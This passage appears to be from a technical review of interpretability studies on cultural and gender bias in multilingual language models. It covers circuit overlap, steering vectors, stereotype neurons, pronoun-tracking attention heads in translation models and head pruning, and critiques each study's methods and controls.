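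Neither study measured cultural bias. The ablations show that a model can lose cultural knowledge, but not whether it becomes more or less likely to assume a Western setting.

### Do circuits follow the language or the culture?

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce an output. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, compared the circuits that Gemma 2 2B used to complete statements such as "The most famous football player in the UK is". They adapted 50 statements to seven countries and translated them into each country's language variety.

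To build the circuits, they used transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then measured how far two circuits overlapped:

overlap = Σ min(*a*ₑ, *b*ₑ) / Σ max(*a*ₑ, *b*ₑ)

Here *a*ₑ and *b*ₑ are the strengths of connection *e* in the two circuits. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no shared connections score 0.

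The overlap was only 0.01 to 0.03 for statements about the same country in two unrelated languages, such as Spanish and Chinese, but 0.04 to 0.60 for statements about different countries in the same language. Cho and colleagues conclude that the language of a question affects the model's internal path more than the culture it concerns. They can't explain one exception, the unusually low overlaps in Korean for statements about North and South Korea, which were 0.10 in the South Korean version and 0.04 in the North Korean one.

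The length of the countries' names could explain much of this. The table shows overlaps for statements in American English and European Spanish. The word counts include the article in "the US", "the UK" and *el Reino Unido*.

| Countries | Words in English names | Overlap in English | Words in Spanish names | Overlap in Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea, North Korea | 2, 2 | 0.44 | 3, 3 | 0.57 |
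| South Korea, UK | 2, 2 | 0.37 | 3, 3 | 0.40 |
| South Korea, US | 2, 2 | 0.37 | 3, 2 | 0.16 |
| US, UK | 2, 2 | 0.56 | 2, 3 | 0.27 |
| Spain, China | 1, 1 | 0.43 | 1, 1 | 0.49 |
| US, China | 2, 1 | 0.19 | 2, 1 | 0.18 |
| South Korea, Spain | 2, 1 | 0.17 | 3, 1 | 0.15 |

The overlap is high when the two names have the same number of words and low otherwise. Culture doesn't easily explain why South Korea would resemble the United States in English but not in Spanish. If the method compares features position by position, one extra word shifts everything after it and makes similar circuits look different. With such a comparison, translations would have almost no overlap however the model handles culture, because they differ in length and word order. The two Koreas also have a high overlap in English and Spanish, which suggests that the exception comes from the Korean wording.

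This explanation is untested, and a fair comparison would need statements of equal length. Cho and colleagues also didn't change any part of the circuits to see whether the answers changed, so their evidence is correlational.

### English as an internal pivot

Other research suggests that models partly translate what they read into English internally. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) describes the best-known result, published by Wendler and colleagues in 2024. Wendler's team took vectors from each layer of Llama 2 during translation and worked out which words each vector would predict if the model stopped there. In the middle layers, English words were more likely, even when the model was translating between two other languages. When translating French into Chinese, for instance, the model might pass through a state close to the English word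 "flower" before producing the Chinese word.

This may mean that the model's concepts are biased towards English, as Wendler and colleagues believe. Or the middle layers may hold concepts that belong to no language, and these look English only because the vocabulary used to read them is mostly English. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) cites studies on both sides.

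Reading off likely words, like using a probe, doesn't show what later layers use, so it can't settle the question. An English-like state also doesn't necessarily contain American assumptions. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange". It correctly answered "green" when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, so it had learned the Japanese fact but didn't use it by default.

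### Steering towards local answers

Veselovsky and colleagues call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. To measure it, they gave models questions with one American and one local answer, on topics such as likely names and cities. They asked either in the local language with no other clue, or in English after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Stating the country raised the share of local answers by 35 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 22 points in the larger Gemma 2 27B. Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed most of the gap.

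They then searched Gemma 2 9B for the layers involved by copying the last token's vector from a prompt that indicated the culture into one that didn't, one layer at a time. Doing this between about layers 23 and 30 made the local answer more likely, which is causal evidence that these layers are involved. The same layers mattered whether the culture came from the language of the prompt or from an explicit statement.

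Next, they calculated a steering vector. They averaged the model's vectors for prompts that stated the country, subtracted the average for prompts that didn't, and added the result while the model was answering:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the model's vector at one layer, *v* is the steering vector and α sets its strength. The table gives the percentage of local answers. The "other cultures" column uses the average of the vectors for every culture except the one being tested.

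| Culture | No country stated | Own vector added | Other cultures' vectors added | Country stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 77.7 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 70.1 | 67.8 | 91.3 |
| United States | 59.9 | 74.3 | 66.4 | 89.5 |

Guessing would give 50%, so without steering the model made little use of the language as a clue. On questions about cities, however, it chose the local answer only 42.6% of the time, which indicates an American default. A steering vector reduced this bias, raising the figure to 79.7%, but stating the country worked better than steering for every culture.

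Surprisingly, the vectors from other cultures also helped, so the model may have a general direction for answering according to the place a prompt comes from. Because one option was always American, these vectors might only steer the model away from the American answer. But that would not explain why they also helped with the United States, or why Veselovsky and colleagues saw a similar improvement when the options came from several cultures.

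Gemma's short stories stayed more varied when the model was steered than when it was told the country. A language model acting as judge also rated the steered stories as less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture, but no one from the cultures concerned rated them.

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of a few features from a very large set. They looked for the features whose activity best predicted which of 22 countries a statement described. Some countries shared features, such as one for olives and olive oil in Mediterranean countries. When prompts named no culture, 33.1% of responses had feature patterns closest to those of the United States and 26.9% to those of the United Kingdom.

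Steering Gemma 2 9B by strengthening a country's features made its stories more faithful to that country's culture than naming the country in the prompt did, according to two language models used as judges. The steered stories won 48% of the comparisons on faithfulness and lost 24%. In comparisons on rarer cultural details, they won 53% and lost 17%. A story might win such a comparison just by mentioning more dishes and festivals, so these results are weak evidence that the stories reflect a different way of life.

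Values are harder to steer than foods or names. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, rewrote survey questions as practical choices. For example, a question about the importance of religion became a choice about whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They placed three small models on the same two-axis map of values that Tao and colleagues used, then tried to move them towards Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

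Steering combined with a prompt about the country brought the models closer to the survey results than either did alone. The improvement was statistically significant for every pairing of model and country except Gemma with Denmark. Dang and colleagues chose the steering strength using each country's actual survey position, so the method requires knowing that position in advance.

Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. With steering alone, the unintended movement was 72% to 81% as large as the intended one. The two axes also correlate across countries, at 0.47, so the models may have learned a real association. Even so, a developer can't easily make a model more secular without also changing its answers about trust or self-expression. In the version where Dang and colleagues calculated the vectors with the country prompt in place, accuracy on general questions fell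 from 60.8% to 53.0% in Gemma, from 73.4% to 70.4% in Qwen and from 58.5% to 56.7% in Llama.

All three steering studies assume that the model already has the cultural knowledge it fails to use. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) supports this assumption with tests of mythological knowledge in 18 models, which suggest that the models suppress this knowledge at the output stage. It contrasts this result with an earlier study, CultureScope, which found that a model's representations of less-documented cultures were entangled with those of dominant ones. Both problems could occur in the same model, but steering at a late layer seems more likely to help with suppression than with entanglement.

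### Stereotype neurons in four languages

Gamboa and colleagues compared two ways of finding neurons that contribute to stereotypes in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B.

For activation probability entropy, they recorded each neuron's activity on stereotypical sentences about gender, age, religion and four other subjects, and on Wikipedia sentences as the unbiased comparison. They acknowledge that the two sources also differ in style. A neuron could therefore seem biased only because it responds to short, informal sentences.

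The other method, integrated gap gradients, applies integrated gradients to a neuron's activation instead of to the input words. The model fills the blank in a sentence such as "___ are always too sensitive about things". If *d*₁ is the more stereotypical answer ("Women") and *d*₂ the less stereotypical one ("Men"), the score of a neuron with normal activation *w* is

IG²(*w*) = (*w* / *m*) Σₖ ∂[ *P*(*d*₁ | *kw*/*m*) − *P*(*d*₂ | *kw*/*m*) ] / ∂*w*

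where *k* runs from 1 to *m*, the number of equal steps between an activation of zero and *w*. Gamboa and colleagues used 20 steps.

Suppose a neuron has a normal activation of 2 and the program takes four steps, with slopes of 0.02, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02. The score is (2/4) × 0.20 = 0.10, so the neuron adds about 10 percentage points to the gap. Using only the slope at the normal activation would give 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, less than half of the effect.

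Unlike the original CrowS-Pairs scoring, this method compares the probabilities of the words that differ. A neuron that makes "Women" more likely than "Men" in any sentence would therefore score highly, even if it had nothing to do with sensitivity. Comparing each neuron's scores on stereotypical and neutral sentences would help rule this out.

Gamboa and colleagues switched off 500 neurons found with integrated gap gradients and measured the BBQ score on ambiguous questions. A positive score means that answers lean towards the stereotype. The average score fell from 0.47 to 0.07 in Llama (85%), from 0.60 to 0.47 in Gemma (22%) and from 0.39 to 0.29 in Olmo (26%). Switching off the neurons found with the entropy method lowered it by 20%, 1% and 5% respectively. Each cell below gives the score before and after switching off the integrated gap gradient neurons.

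| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.37 → 0.05 | 0.54 → 0.48 | 0.40 → 0.36 |
| Chinese | 0.62 → 0.12 | 0.62 → 0.46 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| German | 0.21 → −0.01 | 0.58 → 0.37 | 0.55 → 0.52 |
| Filipino | 0.34 → 0.00 | 0.58 → 0.48 | 0.41 → 0.18 |

The languages are hard to compare because the German questions cover only gender and the Filipino questions cover only gender and sexual orientation, while the English and Chinese questions cover all seven subjects.

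Llama's bias score fell sharply, but so did its accuracy on general-knowledge questions in the four languages, from 53.5% to 43.2%. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points in Gemma and 1.5 in Olmo. Random answers would also give a BBQ score near zero, and Gamboa and colleagues don't report how often the models answered "unknown" or whether they could still answer questions whose story gives the answer. Olmo is the more convincing success, because its bias fell by a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy.

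### The missing random control

Gamboa and colleagues did not switch off random neurons for comparison. That comparison was especially important here because they measured bias only on the 150 stereotypes with the highest scores in the original model. Scores chosen for being high tend to fall after almost any change to the model, including one that only makes its answers less consistent.

The entropy results partly substitute for a control with random neurons. The entropy method selected an average of 747 neurons per kind of bias in Llama and more in the other two models, yet switching them off had less effect than switching off those from integrated gap gradients. The number of neurons alone therefore doesn't explain the result. But most of the neurons from integrated gap gradients were in the top layers, close to the output, where they may affect many word choices, so a fair control would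 use random neurons from the same layers.

Llama 3.1 8B also seems easy to disrupt. In Yamamoto and colleagues' experiments, switching off about 4,300 random neurons lowered its accuracy by 4 points on common-sense questions and by almost 9 on matching questions to passages. Although 4,300 neurons is far more than 500, these drops make a random control especially important for this model.

In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) measured whether models continue English sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them", then altered the connections that contributed most to the difference. This reduced the bias more than a control that altered the same number of random connections, so their method had found connections relevant to the bias. Altering the selected connections also substantially worsened the models' grammar judgements, common-sense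 answers and text prediction. The most important connections changed after fine-tuning, even on the works of Shakespeare, so a list of biased parts may not remain accurate after further training.

### Do languages have separate bias neurons?

Gamboa and colleagues also selected the top 500 neurons for each language and counted how many each pair of languages shared. The overlap ranged from 6.6% for Chinese and Filipino in Olmo to 30.6% for Chinese and English in Llama. They conclude that each language's neurons are largely distinct, and that models encode bias more similarly in languages with a lot of training text.

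"Largely distinct" is correct as a description of the lists, but the overlaps are much larger than chance would produce. Llama has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share an average of

500 × 500 / 459,000 ≈ 0.54 neurons

or about 0.1%. Chinese and English share 153. Even if all 500 neurons for both languages were in the top two layers, which have about 28,700 neurons between them, chance would give an overlap of only 1.7%. The languages therefore share a substantial set of neurons, although some of these may respond to the fill-in-the-blank format rather than to stereotypes. Yamamoto and colleagues corrected for a similar problem by subtracting scores on prompts without the question.

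An overlap of 30% could even be close to the highest this method can detect. Two lists of neurons based on different English sentences would not match perfectly either, and Gamboa and colleagues don't report how much they would overlap. If two halves of the English sentences gave an overlap of 35%, for example, then 30.6% between English and Chinese would mean that the languages use nearly the same neurons.

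The low overlaps for Filipino may come from the topics of the sentences. All 1,000 Filipino sentence pairs concern gender or sexual orientation, compared with 58% of the English pairs, 34% of the Chinese and 31% of the German. In Llama, the neurons for one kind of bias overlapped with those for the other kinds by only 14% to 39% on average, so a difference in topics could produce low overlaps between languages even if the model treated the languages identically. A fairer test would use only pairs about gender and sexual orientation in all four languages. An even better test would switch off the neurons found with Chinese sentences and measure bias in Filipino.

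Gamboa and colleagues suggest that biases about gender, nationality and social class are central to how models represent bias in general, because the neurons for these subjects overlap most with those for the other subjects. The evidence for gender is mixed, since its overlap ranked third of the seven subjects in Llama and second in Olmo, but last in Gemma.

Their evidence on training is more consistent. The distribution of bias neurons across layers hardly changed over eight checkpoints from Olmo's post-training. This suggests that the model acquired the pattern during pretraining, and that later training to follow instructions and give safer answers did little to change it.

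## Attention heads that carry the pronoun's gender, 2025 to 2026

DAMA and 2DAMA edit feed-forward layers, but translating "the doctor" correctly in a sentence with "she" also depends on attention heads. These heads carry information about the pronoun's gender to the position where the model writes the article. In November 2026, Manna and colleagues published a search for these heads in TowerInstruct, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus. They switched heads off and recorded whether the model still chose the right article.

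### What translation training changes

TowerPlus follows pronouns far better than Gemma2, the general model it came from, but has a stronger masculine default. In an earlier study, Manna and colleagues suggested from one family of models that instruction tuning reduces this default. TowerInstruct and GemmaX2 fit that suggestion in all four target languages. GemmaX2 and TowerPlus both started from Gemma2, so the difference between them must come from their later training. Developers therefore can't count on translation training to weaken the default.

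TowerPlus's stronger masculine default may partly reflect less stereotyping. If Gemma2 used feminine forms mainly for nurses and housekeepers, a model that stopped doing so would have a higher masculine share and fewer stereotypes. In Spanish, 87.0% of the pairs that Gemma2 got right involved occupations associated with women, compared with 48.2% for TowerPlus, which gives this explanation some support. But those pairs all contain a pronoun, and the Prior Bias figures don't separate occupations, so the explanation remains a guess.

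### Finding the heads and switching them off

The experiment had four steps:

1. For every head, Manna and colleagues recorded how much attention it paid to the pronoun while the model was writing the article and noun for the occupation.
2. They averaged these weights over the pairs that the model had translated correctly, separately for "she" and "he", and ranked the heads.
3. They set the output of the top head to zero, then the top two, and so on up to 20. Each time, they compared the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles.
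4. They repeated this with randomly chosen heads.

The article's gender matched the noun's in at least 97% of the translations checked. The method doesn't work in German, where *der* is masculine in the subject of a sentence but feminine in some other positions. The researchers therefore used only Italian, French and Spanish, and left out phrases such as *l'artiste*, which don't show gender.

The table shows how often the model's preferred article changed from the right gender to the wrong one.

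| Model | Target language | Heads switched off | "She" sentences that became masculine | "He" sentences that became feminine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TowerInstruct | Italian | 4 (0.4%) | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| TowerInstruct | French | 5 (0.5%) | 79.1% | 4.3% |
| TowerInstruct | Spanish | 6 (0.6%) | 74.7% | 6.2% |
| GemmaX2 | Italian | 12 (1.8%) | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| GemmaX2 | French | 17 (2.5%) | 51.9% | 8.1% |
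| GemmaX2 | Spanish | 17 (2.5%) | 51.1% | 5.0% |
| TowerPlus | Italian | 7 (1.0%) | 27.2% | 0.6% |
| TowerPlus | French | 16 (2.4%) | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| TowerPlus | Spanish | 15 (2.2%) | 19.2% | 0.6% |

Switching off up to 20 random heads hardly changed the probabilities. This is strong evidence that TowerInstruct depends on a few of its 1,024 heads to translate "she" correctly. Many of the heads that attended most to the pronoun were the same across target languages, which makes sense because the English pronoun is the same in each case.

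TowerPlus was much harder to disrupt. Manna and colleagues suggest that it may spread gender information more widely. It may also have been more confident initially, in which case an equal loss of information would change its choice less often. It is hard to compare the models precisely because the researchers chose the number of heads for each row by looking at where the effect levelled off.

They also tested each model on different sentences, because they used only pairs that the model had translated correctly and in which it preferred the right article. For Italian, this left 358 of the 1,582 pairs for TowerInstruct, 403 for GemmaX2 and 673 for TowerPlus. The results therefore show only what the models rely on when they translate correctly. When a model fails, the same heads might be ignoring the pronoun or passing on its gender too weakly to matter, and the experiment can't distinguish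 these cases.

### Are these heads specifically feminine?

Manna and colleagues describe the heads as particularly responsive to feminine cues. In their view, the model uses the masculine by default and needs evidence from the context to override that default.

The masculine default is well supported, but the flip rates don't show that the heads are specifically feminine. If switching off some heads left a model unable to tell "he" from "she", it would write the same article in both sentences of every pair, and exactly one of the two would be wrong. The two flip rates would then add up to 100%, and the model's default alone would determine the split. A model that defaulted to the masculine in 90% of pairs would have flip rates of 90% for "she" and 10% for "he", even if the heads had carried both pronouns equally well.

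TowerInstruct comes fairly close to this. Its two rates add up to 84% in Italian, 83% in French and 81% in Spanish. In Italian, 89% of its flips were towards the masculine, while it used the masculine in 76% of sentences without a gender cue. For all nine combinations of model and language, the share of flips towards the masculine was 4 to 22 percentage points higher than the Prior Bias.

That excess could mean that the heads carry "she" more strongly than "he". But it would also appear if the ablation removed only part of the pronoun's influence. A weakened pronoun can still override a weak default but not a strong one, and the strong defaults are mostly masculine. (This reasoning assumes that the researchers switched off much the same heads for "he" and "she", which they had ranked separately.)

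A breakdown by stereotype gives more direct evidence that the heads also carry "he". In the table, a case is stereotypical if the person's gender matches the usual association with the job. All figures are for GemmaX2.

| Target language | Women, stereotypical job | Women, other job | Men, stereotypical job | Men, other job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian | 31.3% | 69.8% | 0.0% | 15.6% |
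| French | 24.4% | 71.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% |
| Spanish | 27.5% | 66.6% | 0.0% | 12.6% |

Without these heads, GemmaX2 changed almost no male mechanics to women, but it did change some male nurses. The heads must have been helping it use "he" in the sentences about nurses. Without them, GemmaX2 also relied partly on the stereotype, since it kept the feminine for most women in jobs associated with women. TowerInstruct showed the same pattern more weakly. In TowerPlus, stereotypes made little difference for women.

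The remaining evidence for a feminine mechanism is that the models attended more to "she" than to "he". The difference was statistically significant for every model and language tested, but attention doesn't show how much either pronoun contributed.

A better test would swap the heads' outputs between the "he" and "she" sentences instead of deleting them, as in causal mediation analysis. If the heads carry both genders, "he" sentences should often become feminine. Researchers could also switch off the heads in sentences with "they". This should have little effect on the choice of gender if the heads only pass on "he" and "she", but it would change the masculine share if the heads also help set the default gender.

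### The same asymmetry in speech translation

In speech translation, where the speaker's voice can indicate gender, Conti and colleagues also found that masking parts of a recording caused more changes from feminine to masculine than the reverse. They suggested a masculine default as the reason. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, a follow-up by Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), tests that explanation more directly.

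The researchers replaced all of the decoder's input from the recording with zeros, so it could rely only on the translation so far and on what it had learned about the target language. Their Transformer model then gave masculine forms an average of 74% to 81% of the probability, depending on the language, compared with a masculine share of 68% to 71% for the same words in its training data. Their Conformer model had a weaker masculine preference, at 63% to 64%.

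If the default causes the asymmetry, the Conformer should show less of it. The table gives the share of words whose gender changed when the researchers masked up to 20% of the recording, starting with the parts that mattered most for gender.

| Target language | Transformer, feminine words | Transformer, masculine words | Conformer, feminine words | Conformer, masculine words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
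| Spanish | 60.8% | 19.2% | 47.5% | 33.6% |
| French | 66.7% | 24.9% | 51.0% | 37.6% |
| Italian | 52.2% | 21.1% | 44.7% | 41.3% |

The gap is much smaller in the Conformer, as the default explanation predicts, but the two models also differ in other ways. The Conformer translated 39% to 50% of women's words with the right gender, compared with 77% to 81% for the Transformer, so it was already using the voice correctly less often, which left less to disrupt.

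The speech models also seem to use a pronoun. In the Transformer, "I" was the most influential word in 36% to 46% of the cases that flipped. "I" has no gender in English, but a recording of it contains information about the speaker's voice. The model seems to use "I" to connect a word such as "student" to the speaker, much as a text model uses "she" to connect a woman to her job.

In Spanish, 173 of the 197 feminine words the Transformer produced were more common in the masculine in its training data, so it was not simply choosing the more common form of each word. It seems to have learned a general preference for masculine forms that the voice could override.

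### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because a head multiplies the weight by a vector that may be small. A head that gives "she" a weight of 0.5 and multiplies it by a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.05. A head with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.2, which is four times as long.

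Information can also move indirectly. One head could copy the gender of "she" to the full stop, and a second head could read it from there when the model writes the article. The second head would matter a great deal without attending to "she" at all.

Defenders of attention analysis reply that the weights can still be useful clues. In their earlier study, Manna and colleagues checked whether heads always attended to pronouns. One head in TowerInstruct gave the feminine pronoun a weight of 0.19 when the model was writing the occupation the pronoun referred to, but only 0.04 when it was writing the other person's occupation. This showed that the head was selective, but not that its output changed the translation.

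The ablation experiment answers that part of the objection by showing that attention was a good way to shortlist heads. When Manna and colleagues switched off the heads they had chosen by attention, the translation changed, while switching off random heads had almost no effect.

It was worse at ranking the heads on that list. For GemmaX2, switching off the top head reduced the probability of the right feminine article, but a larger drop came only with the seventh head in Italian and French and the twelfth in Spanish. Some heads in between had received more attention yet seemed to matter less, although they may have compensated for each other.

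The method also misses indirect routes, as Manna and colleagues acknowledge. These could be important in TowerPlus, whose flip rates in Italian add up to only 27.8%. At least 72% of the pairs therefore still had the right article in both sentences after the researchers switched off seven heads. Most of the information about the pronoun must have reached the article some other way, perhaps through heads further down the list.

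Changes in attention during training are also hard to link to better translations. After translation training, TowerPlus's attention to both pronouns was significantly higher on average in all four languages. GemmaX2's attention to "she" didn't increase significantly in Spanish or French, yet its MPA was more than three times Gemma2's in both languages. The attention comparison used only pairs that both the original and the trained model got right, so it can't show what changed in the pairs that GemmaX2 learned to translate during training.

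### Switching off heads to reduce bias

Manna and colleagues diagnose the problem but do not try to fix it. Other researchers have tried to reduce bias by permanently switching off heads, or pruning them, mostly in models that write English text. An early search for heads to prune, *Bias A-head?* (2023), scored them by their gradients. According to a summary in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), switching off the highest-scoring heads reduced measured bias with little harm to the model.

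Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, measured how toxic a model's text became after prompts about different groups. If *T*ₛ is the average toxicity for group *s* and *T* is the average over all groups, then

bias = Σₛ |*T* − *T*ₛ|

For instance, toxicity scores of 0.6 for a prompt about a trans father and 0.8 for one about a gay father give a bias of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The researchers switched off one head at a time and recorded the change in bias and in perplexity. They kept the heads that mattered most for perplexity and, from the rest, pruned those that contributed most to bias. Gender bias fell by 8% (in Llama 2) to 39.5% (in a GPT-Neo model).

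Testing heads one at a time misses how they interact, but Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, which gives 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, and testing one takes about 13 minutes. In *Attention Pruning* (2025), Dasu, Rashid and colleagues trained small networks to predict the bias and perplexity of a combination, then used those predictions to guide their search. Each cell below gives bias followed by perplexity, and lower is better for both.

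| Model | Original | Attention pruning | Best random pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.402 / 43.6 | 0.255 / 52.1 | 0.292 / 56.3 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.446 / 11.7 | 0.264 / 13.2 | 0.379 / 14.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.400 / 6.8 | 0.316 / 7.2 | 0.377 / 9.5 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.399 / 35.6 | 0.241 / 41.9 | 0.168 / 54 million |

The search clearly helped in GPT-J and Llama 2. In GPT-2, the best random pruning achieved three-quarters of the search's reduction in bias. The model with the lowest bias in the table is a GPT-Neo model that produced nonsense after random pruning. As Dasu and colleagues point out, meaningless text has low bias by default. A model that was equally toxic about everyone would also have a bias score of zero.

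Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, found a similar problem with DiffHeads, a method from *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (2025). DiffHeads labels a model's answers as fair or unfair and masks the heads that contribute most to the unfair ones. Alam tested it on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and counted an answer as unfair if it chose a group.

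None of the sets of heads that Alam tested made the models fairer. One set seemed to lower Llama's rate of unfair answers by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the model's output was then too garbled to classify. Results also varied so widely between random sets of heads from the same layers that a comparison with only one of them would have been almost meaningless. The audit used compressed versions of the models and found the heads with only 60 questions, compared with 2,516 in the original study, so it may have missed a real effect.

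Alam's results suggest a stricter control for the translation study too, which is to switch off several random sets of heads from the same layers as the chosen heads. Masculine translations could stay stable even if the ablation did other damage, because a damaged model might also default to the masculine. Manna and colleagues don't report how switching off the chosen heads affected the rest of the translation.

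A gentler approach removes only part of a head's output. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, compared each head's output on sentences with "he" and "she" and found the four directions in which it differed most. Jahan then removed those directions, as in hard debiasing, from the output of 20 heads in each of four small English models. In BERT, the average gap between the model's confidence in "he" and "she" on WinoBias sentences fell from 46.0 to 19.1 points, with almost no change in how well it predicted ordinary text. In GPT-2, the gap fell from 15.3 to 9.8 and perplexity rose from 71.4 to 75.6. Switching off whole heads in GPT-2 reduced the gap slightly less, to 10.5, and raised perplexity to 96.3.

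These results are promising but narrow. Jahan used WinoBias to choose the heads, find the directions and measure the main result. Scores on a second stereotype test didn't improve consistently. As with DAMA, the gap could also shrink if the model became less confident in both pronouns.

Applying this method to the heads that Manna and colleagues found would probably make translation worse. In the English tests, researchers want to remove the difference between "he" and "she" as bias, but in translation the model uses that difference to identify the doctor as a woman. Switching off the heads that carry it produced more masculine errors, so a developer would need to strengthen them instead.

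Manna and colleagues suggest training these heads specifically, but haven't tried it. A test could follow the experiment by Chintam and colleagues, who fine-tuned only ten selected heads in GPT-2 and compared them with random heads. Even if this training worked, it would help only when the source contains a gender cue.
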